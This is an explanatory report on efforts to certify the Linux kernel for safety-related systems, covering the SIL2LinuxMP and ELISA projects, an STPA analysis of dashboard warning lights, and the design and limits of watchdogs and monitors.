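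OSADL describes three ways to certify software. In "compliant development", people follow the standard from the design onwards, which is impossible for a kernel that already exists. A "proven in use" claim applies only to one version on one machine. In "compliant non-compliant development", engineers first collect arguments that the actual process is equivalent to a compliant one, and work out methods to fill the gaps. They then apply these arguments and methods to specific hardware and software, and run extra tests where the evidence is still insufficient.

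In IEC 61508, this argument falls under Route 3S, the assessment of non-compliant development, which has nine demanding conditions. The integrator still needs a requirements specification for the software in its new use, as precise as for any other safety software at the same safety integrity level. The design must be documented, and there must be evidence of systematic testing and review. If the software has functions that the system does not need, the integrator must show that they do no harm. The original development need not have followed the standard, but most of the documents the standard requires must exist by the end of the assessment.

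ISO 26262 has a similar provision in clause 12 of Part 8, on the qualification of software components. Ahmann (2025), in *Safe Systems by OSS*, lists it next to Route 3S as a route to certification. Mc Guire (2014), in *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP*, planned to connect the two:

1. Treat Linux as a safety element out of context, with an assumed rating of ASIL B.
2. Use a subset of POSIX as the requirements and the specification.
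3. Show that Linux meets them with a public POSIX test suite and measurements from OSADL's test computers.
4. Use the clause's provision for components already qualified in another field, and supply that qualification through Route 3S.

The car industry's approval would then depend on approval under the general standard. The second step is the weak point, because POSIX describes what a program can request from the operating system but covers much less of how the system works internally.

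Neither provision gives much guidance on something as large as an operating system. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8926, tries to. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full standard. It covers software that already exists and that nobody developed to ISO 26262, and its examples include an operating system that hosts safety-related applications. Engineers rate such software for provenance (how much the development process leaves in doubt) and complexity (how hard faults are to find). The two ratings together determine what they have to do next:

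| | P1: evidence of a process based on a suitable standard | P2: gaps in the process, but acceptable or manageable | P3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1: no sign of high complexity** | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| **C2: high complexity, but acceptable or manageable** | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| **C3: all other cases** | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I software goes straight to clause 12. For Class II, the engineers plan additional work, which may include analysing the architecture after the fact and dividing the software into smaller elements. Some borderline cases are treated differently. For example, software with high but acceptable complexity can move from Class II to Class I if there is strong evidence of a standard process. Each rating applies only to one version in one configuration.

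Linux is unlikely to get P1 or C1. Its developers follow neither a safety standard nor a general standard for software processes, which makes P1 unlikely. C1 is just as unlikely because of the kernel's size and complexity, which Mc Guire expected to be the hardest to justify. In 2007, he estimated that a kernel for ordinary PC processors used about 175,000 of the 2.4 million lines in the source. The off-the-shelf kernel in an IEC 61508 example had 30,000 lines.

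Three of the remaining four cells in the table are Class II. The fourth, where use is not recommended, applies if assessors reject both the complexity and the process. So the process argument matters most to an integrator who has failed to show that the kernel's complexity is manageable. For other integrators, it affects how much additional work Class II involves but cannot move Linux out of Class II.

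### SIL2LinuxMP and its partners

OSADL tried to use the argument to obtain certification. It introduced the idea at a members' event in June 2012 and held a first meeting in Cologne that July. According to Mc Guire, it met TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, the next day. The project, SIL2LinuxMP, did not start until April 2015. Mc Guire's *GNU/Linux for Safety Related Systems* gave mid-2017 as the target for qualification.

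The aim was to qualify Linux at SIL 2 on an ordinary industrial computer board with one or more processor cores. The certificate was to cover the boot loader, the kernel, the root file system and the C library through which programs call the kernel. Applications were outside the scope, apart from a few utilities.

BMW Car IT, Intel, the robot maker KUKA and two smaller firms were full members at various times. Eleven other companies, including Bosch, Hitachi and Renesas, took part as reviewers. Mc Guire, Andreas Platschek and two colleagues from OpenTech formed the core team. TÜV Rheinland was the certification authority, while its competitor TÜV Süd acted as a consultant. One of TÜV Rheinland's experts was H. Schäbe, whose paper with Braband had criticised the lenient figures for proven-in-use claims on the railways.

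The team meant to certify only part of the kernel. It started from what its example systems needed and excluded as much as it could. Stable kernel release 4.5.2, for example, changed twelve file-system files. Mc Guire kept the directory cache, which all file systems share, and ext4, which is widely used. He excluded two other file systems and was still considering one more. A minimal configuration for an Intel i7 processor needed about 55,000 lines of file-system code, or 8.6% of the total. The team recorded each exclusion so that anyone reusing the results could see where they didn't apply.

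This selection became more formal over time. The agenda OSADL (2017) published for a June 2017 workshop included a defined selection process, acceptance criteria for each software element and reports on whether the element met them.

### Looking for the process in the patch history

The kernel's rules for submitting patches are public, but for certification the team had to show that developers follow them. FOSDEM's *Analyzing the Software Development Life-Cycle using Data-Mining Techniques* describes this as one of the project's major challenges. The team built tools to extract the evidence from the kernel's version history.

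Bug fixes were particularly useful because some carry a "Fixes:" tag, which identifies the change that caused the bug and so shows how long the bug survived. Mc Guire worked through one example by hand, in which a patch introduced an error in a performance-measuring tool and the fix came out 69 days later. He rated the bug as minor and irrelevant to safety.

Only 589 of the 1,643 fixes in the 4.4 series up to version 4.4.13, or 36%, had such a tag. Mc Guire therefore checked whether the tagged fixes were representative of the rest. Across fourteen updates, the number of tagged fixes accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the total number, and he concluded that they were a fairly robust sample. But the two numbers could rise and fall together even if the tagged bugs differed from the others, for example by being easier to trace.

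He also looked at whether the number of fixes per update declined as a version aged, which he took as a possible sign of a stable process. The number fell in five of eight stable series (by about 4% per update in the 4.4 series), rose in one, and showed no clear trend in the other two. He first tried a straight-line model, but it predicted that the number of fixes per update in the 3.10 series would reach zero after about 170 updates and then turn negative, so he replaced it with an exponential curve.

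A decline could mean that the maintainers were steadily removing faults, or that users were moving to newer versions and had stopped reporting faults in the old one. The patch history alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Mc Guire, in *Kernel DLC Metrics, Statistic Analysis and Bug-Patterns*, summed up the wider set of analyses more cautiously, saying that much of the data pointed to robust and mature code but that problems had turned up in some areas.

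### Why no certificate followed

The participants were winding up the project by the summer of 2018. OSADL's *SIL2LinuxMP/SIL2.3* (2018) lists the final presentation and documents on the July agenda. According to OSADL, the safety management plan and the qualification route were still due for final review in September, when the participants were also due to start reviewing further documents.

Bulwahn reported that October that the project had a plan and a route to compliance, which the participants and a safety authority had reviewed. The project had also done initial technical investigations, and its members had learned a good deal in eight three-day workshops about how to interpret IEC 61508 for pre-existing software.

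He does not mention any refusal by TÜV Rheinland in his retrospective. Most of the problems he described concerned how the companies worked together. They had set up SIL2LinuxMP as a research project and underestimated how hard it would be to collaborate on functional safety, which he called a "difficult & mind-bending field". Members who had taken little part found the results hard to use. The project also lacked suitable hardware whose documentation the members could share.

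The hardware problem alone may have ruled out a certificate. In OSADL's description of the route, the arguments for equivalence come first, and engineers then apply them to a specific machine. SIL2LinuxMP seems to have done much of the first step but little of the second, so TÜV Rheinland had no finished system to certify.

According to Sherwood, the project's closing paper, *Certifying Linux: Lessons Learned in Three Years of SIL2LinuxMP* by Platschek, Mc Guire and Bulwahn, described certification as "in reach". The tone had changed since 2014, when Mc Guire wrote that nobody expected the work to be simple but that he did not see it as high-risk. In 2018, Bulwahn and colleagues called assessing a stable kernel "doable - but not trivial" and said that the project's successor would not deliver a pre-certified Linux.

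That successor was ELISA. In its statement for the Linux Foundation's launch announcement, OSADL credited SIL2LinuxMP with "some groundwork". Some of the SIL2LinuxMP research also continued. FOSDEM's *Enhancing testing strategies for critical systems* (2025) traces the statistical path coverage that Allende later developed back to the project. Bulwahn, by then at Elektrobit, revisited the 2018 paper in ELISA's seminar *Certifying Linux* (2024). He found that the field had attracted more experts and commercial interest, but that using Linux in safety-related systems was still challenging. In August 2024, Sherwood concluded that nobody had yet established a generally viable method that certification authorities would accept.

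### What a good process can prove

Even if SIL2LinuxMP had finished and had shown beyond doubt that kernel developers follow their own rules, an assessor would still have to decide what to conclude from that.

The equivalence argument compares the kernel's process with a compliant one, but there is little evidence of how reliable a compliant process makes software. ISO 26262 does not specify the failure rate its methods produce or require anyone to measure it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which promotes good practice in open-source projects, concedes that no set of practices can guarantee software without defects, and that even formal methods fail if the specification is wrong. An assessor who can't measure what either process achieves ends up comparing the activities in each, and the kernel's activities will always differ from those of a compliant process.

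Defenders of Linux can fairly reply that compliant software has the same problem. The supplier of a small operating system with perfect paperwork cannot derive a failure rate from that paperwork either. Sherwood goes further and argues that some required practices, such as the test coverage targets, waste effort on modern multicore computers. He thinks these practices also increase risk by pushing companies to write software from scratch when they could use open source.

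The reply works against anyone who treats compliance as proof of safety. It does less to support Linux, because doubts about the standard's methods are not evidence for the kernel's. A compliant process also produces requirements, design documents and traces that an outsider can use to check the software itself, even if the process did little to prevent faults. The kernel's process produces an excellent record of who changed what and when, but much less that an outsider could check the code against.

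Practice also varies within the kernel. In the figures Mc Guire collected for the 4.4 series, 48% of the fixes in networking had a "Fixes:" tag, compared with 20% in the file systems. The code for disks and other block devices had the highest share, 83%, but his percentages imply that this was five fixes out of six. A missing tag does no harm in itself, but these differences show that subsystems have different habits, so evidence about one maintainer's part of the kernel is a poor guide to another's.

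SIL2LinuxMP addressed this by selecting the parts that matter and assessing each of them. Bulwahn's claim about SIL 2 covered only selected parts for the same reason. This approach works as long as the other parts cannot disturb the selected ones, which is hard to show when all kernel code shares the same memory. It also multiplies the work, because the integrator has to assess many processes.

Another difficulty is that kernel developers have no obligations to the integrator. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker and its supplier sign a development interface agreement (DIA), which sets out who performs each activity and who provides each piece of evidence. No one could sign such an agreement for the kernel community, which makes decisions by consensus and whose licence leaves "the entire risk" with the user. In the email thread reproduced in *Discussion papers related to the Linux Foundation ELISA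 project*, Bulwahn proposed a "pseudo-DIA" instead. It would describe what the community and the user each do in practice, and would offer evidence that the description is accurate in place of a supplier's acceptance of responsibility. Anyone could write this document, because it needs no signatures.

Bulwahn's first example was staff competence. ISO 26262 requires an organisation to ensure that its people have the skills for their tasks, but no organisation employs all the kernel's developers. The integrator would have to find other evidence, perhaps from the developers' record of accepted patches. Another participant in the thread doubted that any agreement was needed, because a carmaker chooses a finished operating system, configures it and tests it.

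An integrator also has to keep monitoring the development process, because the community can change its habits without announcing it. Mc Guire's figures date from 2016, and patches from AI tools have since added to the maintainers' workload. Review may still be as careful as it was then, but an integrator needs new data to claim that for a 2026 kernel.

The most serious gap is that developers never recorded much of the intent behind the code. Reviewers on a mailing list judge whether a patch does what its message describes and whether it breaks anything they know of. Even very good reviews can't replace the missing requirements. Route 3S, clause 12 and ISO/PAS 8926 all call for those requirements, so a better process argument would not remove the need for them.

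Mc Guire offered POSIX as a partial substitute. He admitted that it did not make Linux well specified in the sense of IEC 61508, but he doubted that the commercial Unix-like systems already used in safety applications were much better specified. He may well have been right in 2007, but that would justify treating those systems more strictly as much as it would justify accepting Linux.

### ELISA's working group and the Lighthouse checklist

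ELISA's Open Source Engineering Process working group studies these questions. When it began, its chair explained that process gets so much attention because safety engineers rely on it heavily for confidence in a system and its components (Albertella, 2021, *ELISA's Open Source Engineering Process Working Group*). According to ELISA's *Open-Source Engineering Process (OSEP)*, the group examines how open source engineering processes can help certify systems that contain Linux, and what evidence developers and integrators can supply.

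After years of discussion, the group no longer expects Linux to adopt the processes in the safety standards. Albertella (2026) concluded in *ELISA OSEP working group updates* that this expectation is neither reasonable nor realistic for Linux or any other open-source project without a focus on safety. The group now distinguishes "safe Linux" from "using Linux safely". Engineers who take the second approach document what Linux does in a particular system, build a safety case around the risks, and send improvements to the kernel community when they find a weakness. The group also wants to base its claims about Linux on research that others can repeat, such as a description of how to simulate memory corruption and observe the effects.

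This retreats from the hope that a good process could provide most of the safety case, but it still allows process evidence as one input. Another ELISA group, Lighthouse OSS, is trying to organize that evidence. The group argues that established quality standards assume proprietary development and that none matches how mature open-source projects work. Weiß (2025), in *Best Practices in Open Source and Standards*, described a draft checklist of 26 practices drawn from the quality management standard ISO 9001 and from research on open source. The practices include clearly defined roles, peer review, unit testing and secure funding.

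The group tried the checklist on Xen, which runs several operating systems on one computer, and Yocto, a toolkit for building custom versions of Linux. In both projects, requirements, among other things, were hard to evaluate. "Extensive" unit testing needed a definition. Xen's documents contradicted each other in places, and Yocto was less formal about roles and decisions. At the end, Weiß asked the audience which of the two was better.

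A proposed scale from 0 to 4 would make such comparisons easier. It rates how robust a practice is, from no process to one that the project monitors and continuously improves, and how good the evidence is, from none to independent or automated verification. The evidence has to be public. The group has not settled how much weight to give each practice, and some have a doubtful connection with safety. One recommended practice, for example, is permissive licensing. The kernel's licence is not permissive, since anyone who distributes a modified version must share the source, but that has no obvious effect on safety.

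Several older schemes partly overlap with the ELISA checklist. *Comparing ELISA Lighthouse OSS SIG checklist with Existing OSS Best-Practice Frameworks* (Urribarri and Ahmann, 2026), presented at the London workshop in June, examines three of them. The OpenSSF badge is the most practical. A project answers questions about its own practices, software checks many of the answers, and the project earns a passing, silver or gold badge. OpenSSF describes the badge as voluntary self-certification. It is strongest on development, testing and security. The Apache Project Maturity Model focuses on governance and community health, and the Trustable Software Framework organises evidence about a particular release.

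Lighthouse is meant to cover nearly all of these areas and to check whether the project has really made each practice part of its work and whether there is observable evidence. Urribarri and Ahmann left open what should count as evidence and which practices matter for quality but are unnecessary for safety. They also asked whether the group should refer to the existing schemes instead of recreating them.

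In the longer term, they want the checklist to support a future standard. Under ISO/PAS 8926, software gets the best provenance rating, P1, if its process is based on an appropriate national or international standard. A standard written around open-source practice might therefore one day allow the kernel to qualify for P1, though assessors would have to agree that the standard was appropriate. Even then, a kernel with unmanageable complexity would stay in Class II, and its integrator would still have to write the safety requirements.

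## ELISA and the system analysis that limits what Linux must guarantee

The Linux Foundation launched ELISA on 21 February 2019, a few months after the companies behind SIL2LinuxMP ended that project. Its founding members were Arm, BMW Car IT, KUKA, the Linux specialist Linutronix, and Toyota. Kate Stewart of the Linux Foundation said that earlier attempts had lacked the "critical mass" to establish a widely accepted method. ELISA was to bring in more industries, work with certification authorities, and teach open-source developers and safety engineers about each other's practices. Automotive Grade Linux (AGL) hoped ELISA would help it obtain safety certifications for instrument clusters, head-up displays and driver assistance.

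The membership has changed a lot since then. When Honda joined in March 2025, *Honda and KernelCI join the Enabling Linux in Safety Applications (ELISA) Project* (Meanor, 2025) listed Boeing and Red Hat as premier members and Bosch, Nissan and Huawei among the general members. Of the five founders, only Arm and Linutronix appeared in the announcement.

*Elements towards functional safety use cases with Linux in Automotive* (Ahmann, 2022) quotes ELISA's charter, which gives the project the mission of maintaining "a common set of elements, processes and tools" for Linux-based systems "amenable to safety certification". ELISA supplies the material but leaves it to others to take a finished system to an assessor.

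### Working groups and limits

Five working groups cover topics common to all industries: Safety Architecture, Linux Features for Safety-Critical Systems, Open Source Engineering Process, Tools, and Systems. Other groups each contribute a use case from one industry, such as cars, aircraft or medical devices. There are also special interest groups, including Lighthouse and, since April 2026, one for railways. A Technical Steering Committee coordinates all the groups and meets publicly every two weeks. Its chair is Philipp Ahmann of ETAS, a Bosch subsidiary.

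Ahmann's 2022 plan combines the groups' work in a reference system. The architecture and features groups improve its Linux part, the tools and process groups make it reproducible, and each industry group reduces it to what its use case needs. In *Safety Analysis Approach*, Albertella (2023) proposed safety analysis as a common basis for cooperation. An industry group would describe a system and what must not happen in it, and the groups that know the kernel would examine the Linux features that matter to the analysis.

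The plan needs more people than the project has. The group leaders listed in the ELISA Project's *Recap of ELISA Working Group and Special Interest Group Annual Updates 2026* (2026) came from Codethink, Red Hat, NVIDIA, Boeing, ETAS and the Linux Foundation. None came from a carmaker. Because the Automotive group lacks capacity, it now meets as part of the Systems group. Ahmann (2026) writes in *Systems and Automotive WG* that cars are central to many ELISA discussions, but nobody is leading work on the next automotive use case.

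ELISA is open about what it does not do:

- It does not certify Linux. Stoppa (2023), in *A Systematic Approach to Using the Linux Kernel in a Safety Scenario*, argued that nobody can give generic guarantees about Linux safety, because the kernel changes quickly and users customise it for many kinds of hardware.
- It does not ship a safety-certified Linux distribution. Such a product needs safety documentation and long-term support, and in a discussion in August 2026 Ahmann described a role for commercial providers in building products on the open-source base.
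- It does not keep a separate kernel for safety. A separate kernel would lose the continuous improvement of the mainline, which was already Bulwahn's reason in 2018.
- It does not relieve integrators of their legal responsibilities. Only they know the vehicle, its hazards and the rest of its hardware. Ahmann (2026), in *ELISA Project Overview*, adds that the project cannot even ensure that users know how to apply its methods.

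### Starting from the hazard

These limits follow from ELISA's main idea, that safety is a property of a whole system and not of a single component. Suppose a sensor driver repeats its last reading whenever no new one arrives, and a braking program treats every reading as new. Both may meet their specifications, and the car may still fail to brake. Albertella warned that incompatible assumptions between "safe" components lead to integration problems and recalls.

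ELISA therefore recommends starting with the hazard. Engineers describe the system, decide what must not happen, and ask what Linux must or must never do to prevent it. They can then move as many of these requirements as possible to simpler components. Albertella (2023), in *ELISA Safety Analysis Approach*, considers this equivalent to defining the assumptions of use for Linux as a safety element out of context under ISO 26262. This approach is attractive because a full specification of the kernel may be infeasible, while the list of requirements for Linux in one system could be quite short.

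The project chose System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this work. STPA assumes that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even when none of them has failed, as Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, sets out four steps. The control loop for train doors in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* makes a good example:

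1. Define the purpose of the analysis. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, such as a passenger's injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, in the handbook's definition as quoted by the Eclipse Foundation. Open doors on a moving train are a hazard.
2. Model the control structure. This is a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. The door controller can order the doors to open, close or stop. Sensors report the position of the doors and whether someone is in the way, and other inputs report the train's motion, its position and any emergency.
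3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, engineers ask whether it could cause a hazard if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early or too late, or ends it too soon or too late. Opening the doors is unsafe while the train is moving. Failing to open them is unsafe during an evacuation.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. The speed signal might drop out, for example, while the controller still believes that the train is standing at the platform.

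Engineers then turn each unsafe control action into a requirement, such as "the controller must not open the doors unless it has a current signal that the train has stopped", with an exception for emergencies. STPA does not assign an ASIL, so a car project must still rate its hazards under ISO 26262.

### The warning-light example

Many people at ELISA's first workshop, in Munich, wanted to use Linux for safety functions in cars, but few volunteered to do the work. The Automotive group started a little over a year after the project's launch. Ahmann (2021) recalled in *We invite you to get your hands dirty* that confidentiality was a constant worry when the group's members looked for data sheets and reference designs, so they worked with a simulation that anyone could run.

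Suzuki and AGL suggested the warning lights in an instrument cluster, or telltales, as the use case. These used to be mechanical indicators or LEDs, but in a digital cluster, software draws them on a screen along with everything else. Ahmann (2022), in *Automotive WG Update*, gave several reasons for choosing them. They need no complex sensors or actuators, they are typically ASIL A or B, and the driver takes longer to react than the display takes to change. Albertella (2023), in *Telltale Safety Analysis*, suggested beginning with the "Check Engine" light and said the car would need an additional warning for more severe problems.

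The group divided the system into a forward path and a backward path. On the forward path, a dashboard manager supplies the data and Linux's graphics software draws the telltale into the framebuffer, the memory that holds the picture. On the backward path, a checking program reads the picture back and compares it with what the driver should see. The checking program and a safety manager form the safety mechanism, and a watchdog backs them up. Ahmann, who warned that he was oversimplifying slightly, summarized the use case as comparing one region of memory with another within a specified time.

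The steps below apply STPA to this structure. The times are invented for illustration.

The loss is an injury in a crash. The hazard is that the engine has a dangerous fault while the instrument cluster looks normal. The safety goal requires the cluster to stop looking normal within one second after the engine computer reports the fault. A blank screen satisfies this goal because the driver can see that something is wrong.

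The two most important control actions are the dashboard manager's command to show the telltale and the safety manager's confirmation to the watchdog that the picture is correct. If the confirmations stop, the watchdog blanks the screen.

| | Ordering the telltale | Confirming the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The engine has a fault and no telltale appears: hazard | The watchdog blanks a correct display: nuisance |
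| **Given in the wrong situation** | A telltale appears without a fault: nuisance, though drivers may learn to ignore it | A wrong picture passes as correct: hazard |
| **Given at the wrong time** | The telltale appears too late: hazard | The confirmation refers to an old picture: hazard |
| **Ended too soon or continued too long** | The telltale disappears while the fault remains: hazard | Confirmations continue after checking has stopped: hazard |

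Without a check or a watchdog, Linux would have to draw the right telltale within a second and keep it on the screen until the fault is gone. This depends on the scheduler, the memory management and the graphics driver, among other things, and they would all inherit the rating of the safety goal.

With the check and the watchdog in place, a missing or late telltale leads to a blank screen, so the hazards in the middle column no longer depend on the graphics software. The safety requirements come from the right-hand column:

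- The safety manager must not send a confirmation unless a check has passed.
- Each confirmation must refer to a picture that the checking program has only just read.
- Confirmations must stop when the checks stop.

The timing requirement on Linux also changes, because a late check is now a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. Suppose the safety manager confirms the picture every 200 milliseconds and the watchdog waits 300 milliseconds. If the picture goes wrong just after a confirmation, the safety manager doesn't send another, and the screen goes blank 300 milliseconds after the last one, well within the one-second limit. If Linux runs the check 150 milliseconds late, the screen also goes blank, although the picture was correct. This would annoy the driver and might cost the carmaker a warranty repair, but it does not violate the safety goal.

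Ahmann made the same distinction. He wrote that Linux must still be reliable, robust and stable, but that these are not safety properties. The designers should build the system so that the watchdog never has to act.

### What the watchdog needs from Linux

A simple watchdog accepts any signal that arrives in time, and a program stuck in a loop might keep sending one. ELISA prefers a challenge-response watchdog, which sends changing questions that the software must answer correctly before a deadline. If calculating the answer requires the result of the picture check, software that skips the check will probably get the answer wrong. An ELISA Project (2024) leaflet calls an external watchdog of this kind essential. *Safety Linux vs Safe(ty) Linux* (Ahmann and Albertella, 2025) cites the E-Gas concept, a standardised way of monitoring petrol and diesel engine controllers, and suggests that a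 watchdog lets developers assign safety functions to Linux step by step.

Some requirements on the kernel remain. In a use case from the ELISA Project (2024) Safety Architecture group, the kernel has to set the watchdog's timeout and then signal to it regularly. If the kernel set the timeout to 30 seconds instead of 300 milliseconds, the display would look normal but the watchdog would provide almost no protection. The group modelled a monitor that checks the kernel's behaviour while it runs. A carmaker could also fix the timeout in hardware so that the kernel doesn't have to set it.

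A larger question is where the checking program runs, because on Linux a kernel fault could overwrite its data and make a wrong picture look right. *Decoding Safe(ty) Linux Architectural Approaches for Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2025) compares three arrangements, two of which use a real-time operating system (RTOS), a small system designed to meet deadlines.

| Arrangement | Demands on Linux | Where most of the safety work goes | Response to a failure |
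|---|---|---|---|
| The safety function runs on Linux, with a watchdog outside | Typically ASIL B; parts of the kernel need certification | Linux and the watchdog | Shut down or restart |
| An RTOS on a separate microcontroller monitors Linux | QM | The RTOS or an external watchdog | Shut down or restart |
| A hypervisor runs Linux and an RTOS side by side on one processor | QM | The hypervisor, typically at ASIL D, and the RTOS | Shut down or restart Linux |

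A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer between several operating systems. Ahmann gives the telltale checker as an example of the second arrangement. He notes that even there, developers typically add monitoring inside Linux and may have to patch Linux itself.

### What the exercise established and left undone

The telltale work separated drawing from checking, and the same pattern fits other functions. Ahmann suggested parking beeps and surround-view cameras. The group also built a demonstration from AGL's instrument cluster, with a watchdog and a safety application. The ELISA Project's *wg-automotive-safety-app* describes how testers can corrupt the signal on its way to the safety application, or trigger the safe state directly, to test whether the safety mechanisms work.

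The demonstration was meant as an example, and a fully qualified product was out of scope. Ahmann said the group's tools would not pass a safety assessment in their existing form. A real car would also read the picture back through a different interface.

The most important missing piece is an analysis of the kernel. The group left the kernel out of its first analysis so that it could understand the system, and in 2022 it planned to return to it and identify which low-level components the safety requirements depend on. In June 2023 the Open Source Engineering Process group was again defining the scope of the telltale analysis and had not decided whether the watchdog should be inside or outside the control unit. During a review of the text by the GitHub user reiterative (2023), another participant proposed leaving the display to a later iteration. A checker that reads the framebuffer cannot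 detect a failed backlight.

By January 2024, ELISA's Automotive group had concluded that it needed a use case other than telltales, and it listed the industry's conservatism and concern about intellectual property among the challenges (ELISA Project, 2024). The telltale work has shown how to reduce the demands on Linux, but it has not produced a complete set of kernel requirements for any warning light.

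### What the analysis can miss

Stoppa objected that a top-down analysis of the kernel can overlook serious problems. In an STPA diagram of the instrument cluster, the graphics software and the checking program are separate boxes, connected only by the arrows the engineers draw. In the kernel, all the code that serves them shares the same memory, so a graphics fault could corrupt the checker's data even if the diagram shows no connection between them. Engineers who do not already know about this connection have no reason to add it.

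Stoppa proposed a checklist of known low-level failures, beginning with memory, call stacks, scheduling and communication between processes. For every item, a team would have to record a mitigation or explain why none is needed. He wanted engineers to use the checklist alongside STPA, because a list of kernel faults does not show which of them could hurt anyone in a particular car.

Testing can also find gaps. Codethink applied STPA to its Safety Monitor, a program that runs on the company's version of Linux and signals an external watchdog every 100 milliseconds, but only if the critical programs are sending all the expected values and those values are within limits. Codethink then injected faults by making a mock critical program stop reporting, and measured how long the monitor took to react, collecting around 500 samples a week.

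The engineers expected a reaction after 135 seconds in this test, but it came after 117 on average. When a program restarted, the monitor kept the old values and counted from the last of them. While reading the logs, the engineers also found a more dangerous problem that the first STPA had missed. By default, any program could make the monitor pause its supervision of any other program. A faulty program could therefore have switched off the protection for a critical one while the watchdog went on receiving its signals.

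Codethink had the buffer fixed, asked that pausing require explicit permission, and added the pause command to its analysis. The company sells this method and presents the episode as a success for it. The episode is also good evidence that a competent STPA can miss a dangerous failure even in a fairly small program, and the kernel is far larger.

### The example system and SoDeV

ELISA introduced an example system in 2023 so that its groups could try out their ideas on a common design. According to Ahmann (2026), it combines Linux and Zephyr under the hypervisor Xen, which runs them in separate domains, each with its own share of the machine. As in Weber and Halder's design, Zephyr handles control and Linux runs the hardware drivers.

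This arrangement makes sense only if Xen and Zephyr are easier to assess than Linux. Both projects have clearer goals than Linux does. At the London workshop in June 2026, Yuichi Kusakabe of Honda reported that the Xen project was aiming for ASIL D and SIL 3, and the Zephyr project for SIL 3. Xen's developers have adopted around 120 MISRA C rules and directives and check new code against them. Neither project has finished certification to these levels, and Halder and Weber stressed that the complete safety case still has to cover a specific system and its hardware.

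ELISA had trouble maintaining the example system and its build infrastructure, and meanwhile AGL developed a very similar system. The Linux Foundation announced SoDeV, a platform for software-defined vehicles, in *Automotive Grade Linux Launches Open Source SoDeV Reference Platform* (2025). Panasonic Automotive Systems, Honda and an AGL expert group led the work. The platform became available in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Automotive Grade Linux Releases Open Source SoDeV Reference Platform* (2026). The AGL community maintains SoDeV, which combines Xen, Zephyr and Linux, as ELISA's system does.

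ELISA wants to move its work there and concentrate on safety. Its plans for 2026 included updating the telltale demonstration, adding it to SoDeV's instrument cluster and putting the telltale check in Zephyr. In August the project was still working towards the move, and Ahmann was due to discuss which project should maintain which layer in Berlin at the end of September.

Putting the check in Zephyr protects the checking program from faults in Linux, as long as Xen isolates it from Linux. But Zephyr needs a trustworthy copy of the picture. If Linux supplies the copy, a fault could cause Zephyr to receive a correct picture while the driver sees a wrong one. Zephyr would have to get its data from the display hardware, by a route that Linux cannot alter. Ahmann similarly advises designers to consider whether VirtIO, the standard interface through which domains share devices, needs safety certification.

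### SafetyGuard

ELISA's Systems group is also developing SafetyGuard, a monitor for applications on Linux. Duraisamy and Ahmann (2026), in *SafetyGuard*, describe how it works:

1. Each thread of an application regularly sends a heartbeat, a message with a timestamp and a status.
2. Every thread has its own message queue, so SafetyGuard knows where a message came from and one thread's messages do not hold up another's.
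3. SafetyGuard compares the current time with the time of the last heartbeat. If the difference exceeds a limit, it treats the thread as failed.
4. It can then restart the application, put the system into a degraded mode or move it to a safe state. Each carmaker has to define the safe state for its own product.

SafetyGuard is also meant to manage a hardware watchdog, which would catch a complete freeze of Linux. The first phase covers a single monitor with heartbeats, memory monitoring and restarts. Redundancy comes only in the third phase, possibly with two monitors in separate Linux domains under Xen.

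SafetyGuard currently runs as an ordinary application on the Linux system it monitors. It relies on systemd, the large program that manages services on most Linux systems, to start it. A kernel fault could therefore affect SafetyGuard and the application at the same time. For example, if the kernel's clock ran at half speed, a 300-millisecond limit would last 600 milliseconds. SafetyGuard could not detect this error, but a hardware watchdog with its own clock could.

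A heartbeat is also weak evidence that an application's results are correct. A thread may send heartbeats on time while it draws the wrong telltale, so the instrument cluster would still need the picture check. According to the ELISA Project, the developers list requirements, testing, safety evidence, kernel interference and the dependence on systemd as open work. SafetyGuard could already be useful for recovering from application crashes, but it cannot yet support a safety claim.

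### Whether the monitor is independent and can see the failure

SafetyGuard's weaknesses illustrate a general objection to monitoring. A monitor helps only if the fault it is meant to detect leaves it working and changes something it can observe.

Monitors vary in how independent they are of the software they monitor. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for automotive software, has a monitor that runs inside the monitored application. This makes it easier to configure, but the safety argument is harder than for a separate process, according to Eclipse S-CORE's *Health Monitor*. A separate process still shares the kernel, a separate domain shares the processor and the hypervisor, and a separate chip may share the power supply. Each step removes some common causes of failure, but usually adds cost and gives the monitor less information about what happens inside Linux.

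At the London workshop, Stoppa described a chain of monitors that begins with application-specific checks and ends with a hardware watchdog. The checks close to the application can detect subtle errors, and the watchdog can detect when the software running those checks fails. He combines this chain with memory protection inside the kernel, because the result of a check can't be trusted if its data is corrupted.

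Even an independent monitor needs a reference for what counts as a correct result. Telltales are unusually easy to check because the symbol and its position on the screen are known in advance. A monitor for a program that recognises pedestrians in camera images has no such reference. It could check that the program is running and that its results are plausible, but if the program misses a pedestrian, its output may be the same as for an empty road, and the monitor would have to recognise the pedestrian itself to detect the error.

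The need for a simple check can also restrict the design of telltales. Trefz (2026), a product manager at Elektrobit, complains that checking by an RTOS limits them to little more than what cars offered nearly a hundred years ago. He proposes drawing them safely on Linux instead. Elektrobit sells Linux for safety applications, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the limitation is real, because telltales that move, change size or blend into a map need a more complex checker.

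### When the car has to keep driving

The telltale example has a simple safe state, in which the screen goes blank and the driver stops. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can protect people by shutting down. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while.

Ahmann judges that fail-operational use of Linux is not possible today when Linux carries the safety function, and practically impossible when an RTOS monitors Linux. A watchdog can stop Linux but cannot take over steering the car. Stoppa says that his chain of monitors is meant to detect failures and does not guarantee availability.

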